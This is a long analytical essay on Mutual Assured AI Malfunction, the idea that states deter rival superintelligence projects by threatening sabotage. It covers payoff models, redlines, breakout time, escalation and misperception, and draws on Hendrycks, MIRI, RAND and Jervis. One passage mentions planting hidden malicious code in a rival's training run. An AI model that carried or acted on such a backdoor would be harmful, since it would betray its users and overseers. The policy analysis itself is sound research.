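In one respect, the threat behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is easier to believe than the threat behind mutual assured destruction (MAD), because a state would act before a rival could dominate it. Sabotage might prevent that domination, so its benefit could be very large, while a government that has already been attacked gains almost nothing by retaliating under MAD.

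But sabotage could also be very dangerous for the state attempting it, because the developer state may have nuclear weapons. MAIM would operate alongside MAD instead of replacing it, and fear of nuclear escalation would discourage states from going beyond milder sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM does not depend on retaliation, and they compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But in the TIME article, MAIM's proponents say that a rival's destabilizing project should "provoke retaliation". Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM does not depend on attribution (working out who carried out an attack). A state might abandon a recursion because it expects somebody to wreck it, without caring who. That seems right before the project begins, but once sabotage has started, the victim needs to know whom to negotiate with and what concession would end the attacks. If it guesses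 wrong, it may retaliate against a state that did nothing.

Hendrycks expects the standoff to postpone superintelligence rather than rule it out. He told Frazier that states might eventually allow a recursion on more agreeable terms, such as a multilateral project with clear sharing of the benefits.

### Punishment or denial

MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial, because sabotage makes a bid for superintelligence less likely to succeed. MIRI points out that it becomes deterrence by punishment when the threat extends to things outside the AI project, as it does at the top of the escalation ladder.

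Denial has to be very reliable when the prize is large. Suppose a project costs *c*, success is worth *G*, and sabotage stops the project with probability *s*. On average, racing is worth

(1 − *s*)*G* − *c*

If holding back is worth nothing, a state that cares only about its average payoff will race unless the probability that sabotage works, *s*, is greater than 1 − *c*/*G*, where *c* is the cost of racing and *G* is the value of the prize. When the prize is worth 100 times the cost, sabotage has to work more than 99 per cent of the time to deter the state.

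A rival can lower the success rate that sabotage needs by also punishing any state that races. If the punishment did harm equal to half the value of the prize, sabotage would have to work only 49 per cent of the time. MIRI makes a similar argument without numbers. It expects sabotage to delay a project rather than stop it, so an effective threat would probably have to include wider punishment, which raises the risk of war.

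Assurance can have the same effect as punishment. If a state expects its rival to hold back too, and thinks that sharing power is worth half as much as dominating, the figure again falls from 99 to 49 per cent. A cautious government may also refuse a gamble that would benefit it on average, which makes MAIM more likely to work than the calculation implies.

### Is MAIM already the default?

Hendrycks and his co-authors claim that MAIM is already the default condition between states. Its proponents make a weaker claim in the TIME article, where they expect MAIM to become the default. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says only that a regime of threatened sabotage may be a default.

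In March 2025, Hendrycks told Frazier that he was not claiming China was discussing such ideas and did not think they were on its radar. This fits poorly with the stronger claim, because a danger cannot deter a government that has never considered it. MIRI also asks why, beyond export controls, nobody had yet seen states threaten or sabotage one another to stop AI progress.

Delaney estimates how likely the condition is to arise if the United States leads in AI. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. If both happen, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent. But the second step requires actual attacks, and a threat that worked perfectly would never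 be carried out. His figure is therefore closer to the chance that sabotage slows AI than to the chance that fear of sabotage does.

The history of nuclear programmes is a better test, since states have long had reasons to stop rivals from getting the bomb. Hendrycks and his co-authors cite the American deliberations over China's programme that the historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson described in 2000. In 1963 the Kennedy administration sounded out the Soviet Union about action against the programme, without success. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

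The United States did not attack, even though China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. State Department planners had concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not be enough of a threat to justify the risks of attacking. A rival with superintelligence would be far more threatening, so this case is weak evidence about what states would do over AI. It still counts against the idea that a powerful state will reliably disable a project it fears.

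Hendrycks and his co-authors give Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, as their example of covert sabotage. It damaged centrifuges, the machines Iran used to enrich uranium, and is widely attributed to the United States and Israel. MIRI estimates that it affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have, and Iran went on enriching uranium. MIRI expects a similar attack on AI hardware to cause only a slowdown, because the chips vary, different organisations run them, and operators could turn off the power once they noticed something wrong.

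Bombing did more damage. In June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iran for 12 days and destroyed or badly damaged its enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, whose condition is unknown, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Iran had already produced 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said this could be enough for up to ten bombs. In February 2026 the agency could not say how much remained or where it was, according to the Associated Press's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). The United States and Israel attacked Iran again that year, and destroying the nuclear programme was a key aim. In June the agency still did not know what had happened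 to the uranium, according to Financial Express's *Where is Iran’s enriched uranium?*.

The attacks also drove inspectors out of Iran and made its programme harder to observe, which is a problem for MAIM because it relies on both sabotage and inspection. Iran told the IAEA about the Isfahan plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June. Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access to nuclear* that the bombing began that day and that the agency has never inspected the plant. Iran later told the agency that threats and attacks had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable".

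A large data centre, like a uranium enrichment plant, is expensive and hard to hide. Model weights are more like the enriched uranium, because they can survive the destruction of the facility that produced them. A developer can also copy them to other sites. Destroying the data centre could still stop a recursion temporarily, since the weights are of little use for research without large amounts of computing power.

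The Iranian cases support the claim that states will sometimes sabotage a project they fear and can delay it. They are much weaker evidence that the state hosting the project will restrain itself. Iran accepted limits in a 2015 agreement, under pressure from sanctions and threats of attack. After the United States abandoned that agreement in 2018, Iran enriched uranium to a far higher level than before Stuxnet. Iran also had no nuclear weapons, and China had none when American officials considered attacking its programme, but China and the United States both have them now.

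These cases may understate how well threats work, because a programme that a government never started for fear of sabotage leaves little evidence. But they don't suggest that deterrence by sabotage happens by default.

### What MAIM would mean for a private developer

Under MAIM, states threaten each other, but private companies own many of the data centres they would attack. Delaney notes that American companies make many of the key decisions about AI themselves. If China threatened to sabotage an American recursion, the White House would have to persuade or force the developer to stop. The June order against Anthropic suggests that the White House could stop a developer for a few weeks, but a ban on recursion might have to last for years.

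Delaney expects the US government to take a more active role once attacks begin. MIRI says officials might instead let companies press ahead because they fear any interference would take away the country's chance of winning.

The government would also have to know what its own companies were doing. Hendrycks told Frazier that China probably has more insight into American developers than the American government does. He wants developers to report their models' capabilities to officials. Without such reports, a president might not learn that an American company had started a recursion until China complained about it.

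The threat of sabotage makes being first less valuable to a developer. A company that races ahead of its rivals becomes the most likely target, which removes some of the gain that drives the prisoner's dilemma. But the company has reason to count only its own losses. If an attack on its data centre started a war, most of the harm would fall on other people, so the company would take too little care to prevent this. The judgment-proof problem similarly leads companies to take too little care to prevent accidents.

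Hendrycks does not expect companies to halt voluntarily, because he thinks competition largely determines what they do. He hopes states will steer this competition into areas such as robotics, chips and drones.

MAIM would also require developers to tolerate foreign spying. Hendrycks and his co-authors advise them to secure their laboratories against terrorists rather than superpowers. Hendrycks argues that keeping out a superpower would take many years and that a company could lose much of its workforce, since it might have to require security clearances or dismiss foreign researchers. He also thinks such secrecy would make rivals more nervous. For those who prefer MAIM to an American race, Delaney suggests stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is happening and have milder options than missile strikes.

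A developer would have good reasons to refuse to leave weaknesses in its security for other states to use. Spies who can watch a model being trained may also be able to steal it, and customers who send the company confidential documents expect it to keep intruders out. Criminals could also find and exploit a weakness left open for a cautious superpower.

Some precautions would be easier to accept. A developer could separate its research computers from those that serve the public, which would give an attacker less reason to hit both. It could also build new research sites in remote areas, although that would not protect the people who work there.

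## The conditions under which mutual sabotage would be stable

A standoff based on sabotage is stable if the threat of sabotage leaves no state with anything to gain by racing to superintelligence, and if no state would gain by attacking a rival that is holding back. The second condition matters because a state has little reason to hold back if it may lose its data centres anyway.

### When racing does not pay

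The previous section weighed the value of success, *G*, against the cost of the project, here called *K*, and the probability that sabotage works, *s*. Suppose that rivals who sabotage a project successfully also impose an extra punishment, *P*, such as sanctions or damage to other industries. On average, racing is then worth

(1 − *s*)*G* − *sP* − *K*

If holding back is worth nothing, racing stops paying once

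*s* > (*G* − *K*)/(*G* + *P*)

With *G* at 100 and *K* at 10, sabotage has to succeed more than 90 per cent of the time without extra punishment, and more than 75 per cent of the time if the punishment is 20. Here, rivals can punish a state only if its project has failed, because a state with a superintelligence could probably stop them. In the previous section's calculation, they punished every state that raced, including one that had won.

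The success rate that sabotage needs also depends on what a state expects if it holds back:

| What the state expects | Sabotage must succeed more than |
|---|---|
| Sabotage would cost it only the project | 90% of the time |
| Sabotage would also bring a punishment of 20 | 75% |
| The same punishment, but holding back would earn it a share of AI's benefits worth 20 | 58% |
| The same punishment, but a rival will dominate it, at a loss of 100, unless its own project succeeds | 86% |

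In the last case, the prize rises from 100 to 200 because it now includes escaping domination. A state that fears domination is therefore harder to deter than one motivated only by ambition.

Leaders could also badly overestimate what they would gain by winning the AI race. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that even a large lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people, would not let one nuclear power safely invade another. The attacker could not rehearse a strike on every enemy weapon under real conditions, so it could never be confident of destroying them all. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb that the victim smuggled in or sent by undersea drone. If leaders believed this, both racing and sabotage would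 look less worthwhile.

Fear of losing control of a superintelligence also makes racing less attractive. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a careful pace and a faster one that neglects safety. The countries are more likely to speed up when the advantage of being first exceeds the risks they perceive. Otherwise, cooperation becomes more stable. The model leaves out sabotage, but the same reasoning applies to the threshold above. If leaders think a successful project has a 20 per cent chance of ending in a disaster as bad as victory would be good, *G* falls from 100 to 60. With a punishment of 20, sabotage has to work only 63 per cent of the time instead of 75.

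### When sabotage pays

The rival has its own calculation to make. Let *L* be what it would lose if the project succeeded, and *d* the chance that the project will succeed if nobody interferes. An attack costs *C* to carry out and has a chance *w* of starting a war, which would cost *W*. Sabotage pays if

*sdL* > *C* + *wW*

Suppose that *L* is 100, the attack works 80 per cent of the time and the rival loses 5 by carrying it out. A war would be ten times as bad as being dominated, so *W* is 1,000, and the chance of war is 2.5 per cent. The rival's expected loss from attacking is then 30, and it attacks if it thinks the project is more than 37.5 per cent likely to succeed. If the chance of war were above 7.5 per cent, the rival would not attack even a project that was certain to succeed, so its threat would be a bluff.

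The standoff is stable only if racing puts *d* well above 37.5 per cent, holding back keeps it well below that, and the rival can tell the difference.

A stable standoff is harder to achieve with milder sabotage. Suppose that a covert cyberattack works only 20 per cent of the time, but the attacker's expected loss, including from the risk of war, is only 2. The attack is worthwhile whenever *d* is above 10 per cent, so a state might use it against rivals that were holding back. But a 20 per cent chance of being successfully sabotaged would not deter a state that wanted to race. Karl Mueller of RAND, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that good defences may not discourage attacks when the attacker loses little by failing.

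RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a similar result with a formal model of the United States and China. Its simplest version is a prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth but both states end up sabotaging each other. This is a worse outcome than MAIM's proponents hope for, because the states carry out sabotage instead of merely threatening it. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated interaction or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the situation less stable. Repeated interaction has this effect even though it often helps players cooperate by letting them punish betrayal later. However, a prisoner's dilemma assumes payoffs that make cooperation fail, so the model cannot show that real governments face them.

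The timing of an attack matters too. Suppose the rival thinks there is an even chance that a state is racing, and will know for certain if it waits. Using the same numbers as before, attacking now is worth 0.5 × 80 − 30, or 10. If the rival waits, it attacks only if the state is racing, so waiting is worth 0.5 × (80 − 30), or 25, and is the better choice. But if the state is burying its data centres, a later attack might work only 40 per cent of the time. Waiting would then be worth 0.5 × (40 − 30), or 5, and the rival would do better to attack at once. This is why MAIM's proponents worry about states that fortify their AI projects.

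In another RAND study, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine what pushes states towards preventive attacks. The newsletter Import AI summarises their answer as "AI makes war more likely if leaders believe in powerful AI". This creates a dilemma for government advisers, because leaders who know how dangerous superintelligence could be may be more careful with their own projects, but they also have more reason to attack someone else's. Mueller advises the leading state not to oversell AI's military potential. Delaney, by contrast, suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should make China more aware of the danger.

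### Whether states can draw a redline

David Abecassis, writing for MIRI, argues that a redline must meet three conditions. A state must be unable to do what is forbidden without crossing the line, rivals must be able to detect a crossing, and both sides must understand where the line is. He doubts that a redline on AI development can meet them. Training a model to write better software also makes it better at AI research, even if the company doesn't intend that. The company cannot predict how capable the model will be, and new tools or further training can make it more capable after the first tests.

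Developers could also approach a recursion in small steps. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, call this the "salami slicing problem". If the United States automates slightly more of its AI research every month, China may never see a single step that seems worth a confrontation.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Laws also constrain people despite using vague words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that "AGI" would be too empty a threshold to influence anyone, but they expect talks between states to make a redline such as a recursion clearer over time. If the talks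 fail, the rival would learn from an early act of mild sabotage that it had gone too far.

Delaney gives another example of useful ambiguity. Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be more aggressive if it knew that none would.

These examples make a good case that a vague redline can deter, but a recursion differs from them because a developer gains from almost every step towards it. Each step speeds up the developer's research and improves its products, whereas a state gains little from a cyberattack just short of provoking nuclear retaliation. The comparison with law is weaker still, because courts can settle what "reasonable" meant in a particular case, but no court would decide whether an attack on a data centre was justified.

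Mueller points out that a precise redline lets a rival come very close to it without fear, whereas a vaguer threat might have kept the rival further away. A precise redline also commits leaders to a response they may not want to carry out if the rival crosses it.

Progress in automating AI research has made the redline problem harder. In 2025 Hendrycks and his co-authors could contrast a fully autonomous recursion with ordinary AI-assisted research. Amodei has since proposed that developers wait before using their latest models to train new ones, which would achieve little unless models already did a useful part of that work. As AI takes over more of the research, a rival has to judge how much the remaining human researchers contribute. The waiting period would be easier to define than full autonomy, since it depends on dates and on which model a developer uses, but outsiders would still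 need access to check compliance.

### Whether a recursion could outrun the response

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI, describes a similar standoff called the Threat of Sabotage regime. It can last only if states can respond to dangerous AI development within the "breakout time", which is the time a state needs to advance secretly beyond what its rivals will tolerate. If rivals took six weeks to notice a recursion, four to decide what to do and two to disrupt it, they would need twelve weeks in total. They would have about three months to spare if the recursion took six months to produce a superintelligence, but they would be six weeks too late if it took six weeks.

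According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Abecassis worries that a recursion might take only days or weeks. They cite projections of months or years, and add that states could move the redline to an earlier stage of development, which would leave more time to react. Inspections set up to detect a recursion could also help states enforce that earlier limit.

That would help if the recursion were fast, but a very slow one would also be a problem for MAIM. Delaney notes that if progress is slow enough, no state gains a decisive lead and rivals have little reason to attack. MAIM therefore needs a recursion fast enough to give rivals a reason to attack but slow enough for them to stop it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects progress to be too slow and uneven for MAIM's assumptions to hold. He thinks superintelligence will emerge through a thousand small steps, arriving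 in some fields long before others, and that many discoveries will take years to turn into military or economic power. If he is right, no state will face a single moment when it must attack or submit.

Mazarr also raises a problem with fast progress. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could use it to block the attack. A state that fears sabotage therefore has a reason to hurry through the vulnerable period, which is the opposite of what MAIM is supposed to achieve.

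Faster automation of research most directly threatens the condition about time. Barnett and Scher warn that once AI systems can automate AI research, breakout times may be very short even for a state with limited computing power, which would need only to redirect chips it already had. They suggest that states could lengthen the breakout time by dismantling data centres or chip factories, as naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. States might also have to delete their most capable models, but a rival would struggle to verify that no copy remained.

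### Whether losing the project is enough of a threat

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state loses about as much by halting its AI programme as by having it sabotaged, since it loses the programme either way. They therefore question why a state would halt voluntarily when it might succeed by continuing.

This objection is serious because, without extra punishment, a state that races and fails loses only the cost of the project, *K*, compared with a state that held back. That cost may be small, since companies build data centres to serve customers anyway, and using them for a recursion mainly means taking chips away from other work. If *K* is 1 instead of 10, the required success rate for sabotage without extra punishment rises to 99 per cent, as in the previous section.

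But some kinds of sabotage would deprive the state of much more than the project. A missile strike would also destroy data centres that earn money from ordinary customers. If those were worth 60, losing them would count as punishment, and the required success rate would fall from 99 to 62 per cent. The objection is therefore strongest against covert attacks that spoil a training run and weakest against attacks that destroy buildings, but destroying buildings is also more likely to start a war.

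Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that a state would pursue superintelligence at all costs if it expected strong resistance, and they argue that MAIM would be useful even against a state that did. Escalating sabotage would show the state that its rivals were serious, and a threat tied to recursions in particular might lead it to choose less risky methods. The state would also have to divert money from research to protection. If it built heavy defences and refused all negotiations, its rivals would have clearer evidence of its intentions.

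The claim that a threat could steer a state away from the most dangerous methods is plausible, because the state would lose less by giving up one method than by giving up AI development. The argument about protection is less convincing. Suppose that protecting the project raises its cost from 10 to 30. With a punishment of 20, sabotage then has to succeed only 58 per cent of the time to deter the state, instead of 75 per cent. But if the protection also cuts the actual success rate to 50 per cent, the state gains by racing. A state would presumably protect its project only if it expected such a benefit.

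### How long sabotage could hold back a project

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would delay a determined state for long. Such a state could rebuild destroyed data centres, move training to other sites, build underground or spread training across many sites. Abecassis expects developers to recover from a corrupted training run by going back to a copy of the model saved earlier in training. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

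Delays add up only if rivals can keep attacking successfully. Suppose that each successful attack delays a project by a year and that the project succeeds if one attack fails. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping it for five years, rivals need each attack to work about 98 per cent of the time. Defenders also learn from attacks. Barnett and Scher ask whether states would eventually run out of methods as each side strengthened its defences.

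Tabletop exercises offer some evidence of what repeated sabotage might look like. Abecassis reports that in the exercises *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret. Both projects continued, but more slowly. He had not yet seen a scenario in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. He acknowledges that the sample is limited, and the results also depend on what the designers assumed about sabotage.

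Hendrycks and Khoja mainly reply that AI development is vulnerable now, for the reasons in the previous section, and that making it less vulnerable would slow a developer down. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, added that states might agree to keep their computing power concentrated for the sake of stability. The commenter also counted stealing model weights as sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two states.

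The comment about theft suggests that sabotage is better judged by whether it delays a project long enough for a rival to catch up than by whether it stops the project. A rival fears being dominated, so that delay may be all it needs. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. If that gap stayed the same, a six-month delay would close it. During a recursion, however, six months could mean a much larger difference in capability. Stolen weights might not help much either, since Delaney notes that China may have too few chips to compete even with the same models.

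Sabotage can also make a model less useful without delaying it. Delaney suggests that China might insert hidden malicious code into an American training run, or simply claim to have done so. The United States might then hesitate to use the model for military planning. Either tactic would take few resources and destroy nothing, but a government under pressure might use the model anyway.

The spread of data centres probably weakens this part of the case for MAIM. An attacker has more targets to disable, and disabling one may only shift the work to another. But a recursion might still need many chips working closely together, so the number of sites matters less than whether developers can run a recursion efficiently across distant ones. Sabotage will become much less reliable if they learn to do this. Otherwise, a few very large data centres will remain the obvious targets, however many smaller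 ones serve customers.

### Whether a strike would start a war

A state that threatens sabotage can also be deterred. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 American nuclear policy review, in which the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese cyberattack on American data centres could therefore risk nuclear war, and a missile strike would be even more dangerous. Chinese leaders might prefer to accept the risks of an American superintelligence.

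Hendrycks and Khoja use vague nuclear threats to show that deterrence can work without precise redlines. If such threats have protected the American power grid, they may protect American data centres too. The better they work, the less credible a rival's threat of serious sabotage becomes.

The United States could strengthen this protection deliberately. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy of promising massive retaliation for any sabotage, fortifying AI projects and concealing how advanced they are. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without strong agreement on redlines. American leaders might not believe Chinese threats anyway. Delaney notes that China has often issued "final warnings" and then done little.

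Retaliating in kind would often be a weak deterrent. If China destroyed American data centres and the United States destroyed the same number in China, the state that was behind in the race might be content with the exchange. A state with little AI industry, such as Russia, would have even less to lose. To deter such an attack, the victim would probably have to threaten something outside the AI industry, which would make a wider war more likely.

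Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race to superintelligence itself. Sudden breakthroughs and poor information about rivals would push states towards rash attacks whether or not anyone adopted their proposals. A weaker state such as Russia might start a preventive war if it had no other way to stop or copy a rival's project. MAIM's escalation ladder, talks and inspections are meant to make these attacks less likely.

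Rehman and his co-authors call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is self-defence, because the aggressor is the state trying to dominate everyone else. They expect other governments to accept this argument once they understand the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

Rejecting MAIM would not remove the danger of preventive attack, but Hendrycks and Khoja's self-defence argument is much stronger for a project that is clearly close to dominance than for one that only might be. In the example above, the rival attacked whenever it put the project's chance of success above 37.5 per cent, so it could attack a project that was more likely to fail than to succeed. The victim would have little reason to accept that as self-defence and might retaliate.

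In March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. That makes an attack on commercial data centres easier to imagine than it was when Wildeford and Delaney called such strikes "beyond the pale". But it is much weaker evidence about attacks in peacetime, or on the territory of a nuclear power. American companies' expansion abroad could have mixed effects, because a strike on a foreign site might seem less provocative to Washington than one on American soil but would also be an attack on the host country.

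### The Threat of Sabotage regime

Barnett and Scher treat this kind of standoff as one of four broad paths for AI development and are unsure how likely or stable it would be. Its stability depends on how well states can see each other's projects, how effectively they can sabotage them, and how long a breakout would take. It also depends on an escalation ladder without large jumps in severity and with clear ways to step back.

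Mutual sabotage requires rival governments to be able to observe and sabotage each other's data centres, but security measures that keep out terrorists may also keep out those governments. Barnett and Scher ask what an acceptable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers" would be. They also raise a milder option, an international ban on placing data centres in bunkers or on submarines. The ban would keep data centres visible and vulnerable to sabotage, and a violation would be easier to recognise than an intelligence recursion.

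Barnett and Scher rate the regime's risk of war as high, its risk of losing control of AI as medium and its risk of misuse as low. For a world like today's, with little government intervention, they rate the risk of war as medium and the other two as high. On their view, threatening sabotage would therefore reduce some of the danger from AI but increase the danger of war. These ratings are judgements, not measurements. Barnett and Scher favour an international halt to frontier AI development, which they rate as low on all three risks.

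They also see a risk that stable deterrence would not remove. The United States and China might each become convinced that the other would not use AI to dominate it, and then both rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons. Neither would have the same motive to sabotage the other, but either could still lose control of what it built. Fear of losing control could motivate sabotage, but only if leaders took that danger as seriously as the threat from each other.

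### Protecting AI projects instead of exposing them

Some RAND researchers would pursue stability by making sabotage less effective. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He also wants the United States to disperse, conceal and fortify its AI infrastructure, keep up with its rivals in AI and prepare the rest of society for attacks that use AI. In his view, MAIM reverses the logic that kept the Cold War stable, because it depends on both sides being ready to strike first, while nuclear peace depended on neither being able to gain from doing so.

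In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also put resilience first. They want the United States to protect its AI industry and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster however the AI race turns out, rather than to win or slow it.

Resilience lowers *s*, the chance that sabotage works. That supports stability by giving rivals less to gain from attacking, but it also undermines stability by making racing more attractive, because a state can expect its project to survive. Whether the second effect matters depends on *G*, the amount a state could win by racing. If Mazarr is right that no sudden leap is coming, *G* is modest and there is little racing to deter. If Hendrycks and his co-authors are right about recursions, *G* is large and resilience would remove one of the few restraints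 on the leading state.

Mueller argues that protecting AI infrastructure should not alarm rivals much, because a well-defended data centre cannot attack anyone. This is a good answer to a rival that fears missiles or hackers, but not to one that fears the AI being built inside. Such a rival might also attack before the protection was finished, as in the example of the buried data centres. The promises of restraint that Mazarr proposes are partly meant to prevent this, but he concedes that the United States and China trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough.

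Mueller recognises that a state cannot make its AI projects as safe as possible from attack while also leaving them vulnerable to reassure its rivals. He suggests starting with measures that do not require choosing between these approaches, such as getting better at identifying who carried out a cyberattack, which would make retaliation against the wrong state less likely either way. Both approaches would still depend on what each government believed about the other's AI projects. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* describes this dependence as MAIM's critical weakness.

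## How rivals misread each other's projects and threats

A state that wants to stop a rival from building superintelligence has to judge how advanced the rival's projects are and what they are for. The rival has to judge whether the state means its threats. *Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis, 1968) proposes fourteen hypotheses about how governments get such judgements wrong, and three of them bear directly on AI: governments see what they expect to see, think their rivals are more united than those rivals really are, and assume that their own peaceful intentions are obvious to everyone.

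### Why governments see what they expect

Jervis cites an experiment in which people took longer to recognise playing cards printed in the wrong colour for their suit, and sometimes mistook them for normal ones. He argues that officials similarly fit evidence about other states to what they already believe, especially when the evidence is ambiguous and they are confident in their theory. An official who is sure that China is racing to superintelligence will see a new Chinese data centre as part of the race, while a colleague who thinks China mainly wants cheap AI for its factories will see it as support for that view.

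Interpreting ambiguous evidence to fit existing beliefs isn't necessarily irrational, since a government that changed its mind after every report could never settle on a policy. Churchill and Neville Chamberlain both read ambiguous news about Nazi Germany this way. Churchill was right about Hitler, but Jervis doubts that he was any more open-minded than Chamberlain.

Governments overestimate how unified a rival is because they see its finished policies but not the arguments and mistakes behind them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a finding that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. That view would not easily explain why Anthropic and the Pentagon fought each other in court in 2026.

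A government that thinks its own aims are obvious can fail to see that a rival feels threatened. Jervis explains in *Deterrence and Perception* that China entered the Korean War in 1950 because it feared that the United States would threaten it after conquering North Korea. American leaders had no such plan and thought everybody knew that. An American government that considers its lead in AI harmless could likewise wrongly assume that its rivals agree.

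### When a threat restrains and when it provokes

Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) sets out two models of how misperceptions lead to war. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a government in both models wrongly expects its policy to make a rival comply, but the two models involve opposite mistakes.

In the deterrence model, a government makes concessions to an aggressive rival. The rival concludes that the government is weak and demands more, when a firm threat would have restrained it. The usual example is the appeasement of Hitler. In the spiral model, the government threatens a rival that is mainly frightened. The rival takes the threat as proof of hostility and arms itself, and the government takes the new weapons as proof that its threat was justified.

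The stag hunt described earlier shows how a threat can set off a spiral. In that game, a state waits if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to wait, and a fine of half a point for racing lowers that threshold to 25 per cent. Suppose a state is 60 per cent confident that its rival will wait, and the rival then threatens to impose the fine. If the state's confidence doesn't change, the threat gives it another reason to wait. But if the state suspects that the rival wants to race ahead unopposed, its confidence may fall to 20 per cent, and it will race.

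If a fine of more than one point were certain, the state would do better to wait, whatever it believed. In this example, the weak threat is the dangerous one because it alarms the other side but doesn't deter it from racing.

Whether the spiral model or the deterrence model fits depends on what the rival wants. Jervis thought that Cold War theorists who warned of spirals and those who favoured deterrence disagreed mainly about Soviet intentions, rather than about how international politics works. People in the debate over AI also disagree about a rival's intentions. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a state which races may convince its rival to race too, so a mistaken belief in a race can come true. The paper cites a 2025 study that found no sign in Chinese rhetoric or the available evidence on investment that China was pursuing an AGI race.

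But reassurance has limits, because some rivals' aims really do conflict. Jervis believes a more conciliatory American policy might have eased the Cold War only temporarily, since Soviet leaders would still have sought to expand their influence (*Psychology and Security*). If Chinese leaders want to dominate through AI, they will not stop just because they feel safe.

### Capability, intentions, redlines and resolve

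British officials in the 1930s expected each ton of German bombs to do 25 times as much damage as it actually did. They also wrongly believed that Germany had designed its air force mainly to destroy cities. Jervis calls this "self-deterrence" because, although Germany had encouraged the fear, most of it came from the British themselves. Several groups found the error useful. The Royal Air Force owed its independence to the idea that bombing cities was effective, appeasers wanted to show that war would be too destructive, and their opponents wanted Britain to build more aircraft.

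A company that benefits when officials fear Chinese AI is not a neutral source on how capable that AI is. *Against racing to AGI* notes that OpenAI has argued against some regulations, such as rules on copyrighted material, by saying they would hurt America's chances against China.

Intentions are harder to read than capabilities because the same model can serve civilian and military purposes. Hickey (2024) argues in *The GPT Dilemma* that general-purpose models lower the cost of turning civilian AI to military use, so other states struggle to tell why a government is developing it. Jervis describes a similar problem before Germany's invasion of Norway in 1940. The British and Norwegians detected German ships moving towards Norway, but expected them to try to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic. The ships' early course fitted either plan. The more steps two plans have in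 common, the more information an observer needs to tell them apart. Building a data centre for customers and building one for an intelligence recursion involve mostly the same steps, since both need land, power, chips and engineers.

Planners can assume the worst about a rival instead of working out what it intends. Cold War analysts inferred an adversary's intentions from its capabilities and from worst-case scenarios of what it could do with them, according to *When Is Deterrence Necessary?* (Schaub 2009). Governments that applied this method to AI would treat every large data centre as a threat.

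A state can also misunderstand where its rival's redline lies. On 27 November 1941, Washington warned General Short at Pearl Harbor to expect "hostile action" at any moment. Washington meant an attack from outside, but Short took it to mean sabotage. If two parts of one government could misunderstand each other, a Chinese warning against "automated AI research" could easily confuse an American company. Beijing might mean any use of AI to design its successor, while the company might take it to mean only research done without people. Jervis adds that people who spend a long time on a plan tend to overestimate how clear their message about it will be.

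A threat can fail even when the rival understands it, if the rival underestimates how far the threatener will go. Japan's leaders knew that attacking Pearl Harbor meant war, but many expected the United States to fight a limited war and then settle. Similarly, a state that starts a recursion might expect a cyberattack and decide that it could tolerate the damage, without believing that missiles would follow.

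Jervis says that scholars know remarkably little about how states judge credibility. They don't know whether a reputation for resolve belongs to a leader or a country, or how far it carries over from one kind of dispute to another. The American government was willing to shut down Anthropic's models in June, but Beijing may therefore learn little from that about whether Washington would attack a Chinese data centre. The effect of backing down is also hard to predict. Other players may believe a poker player who has just been caught bluffing, because they think another bluff would be too risky for him.

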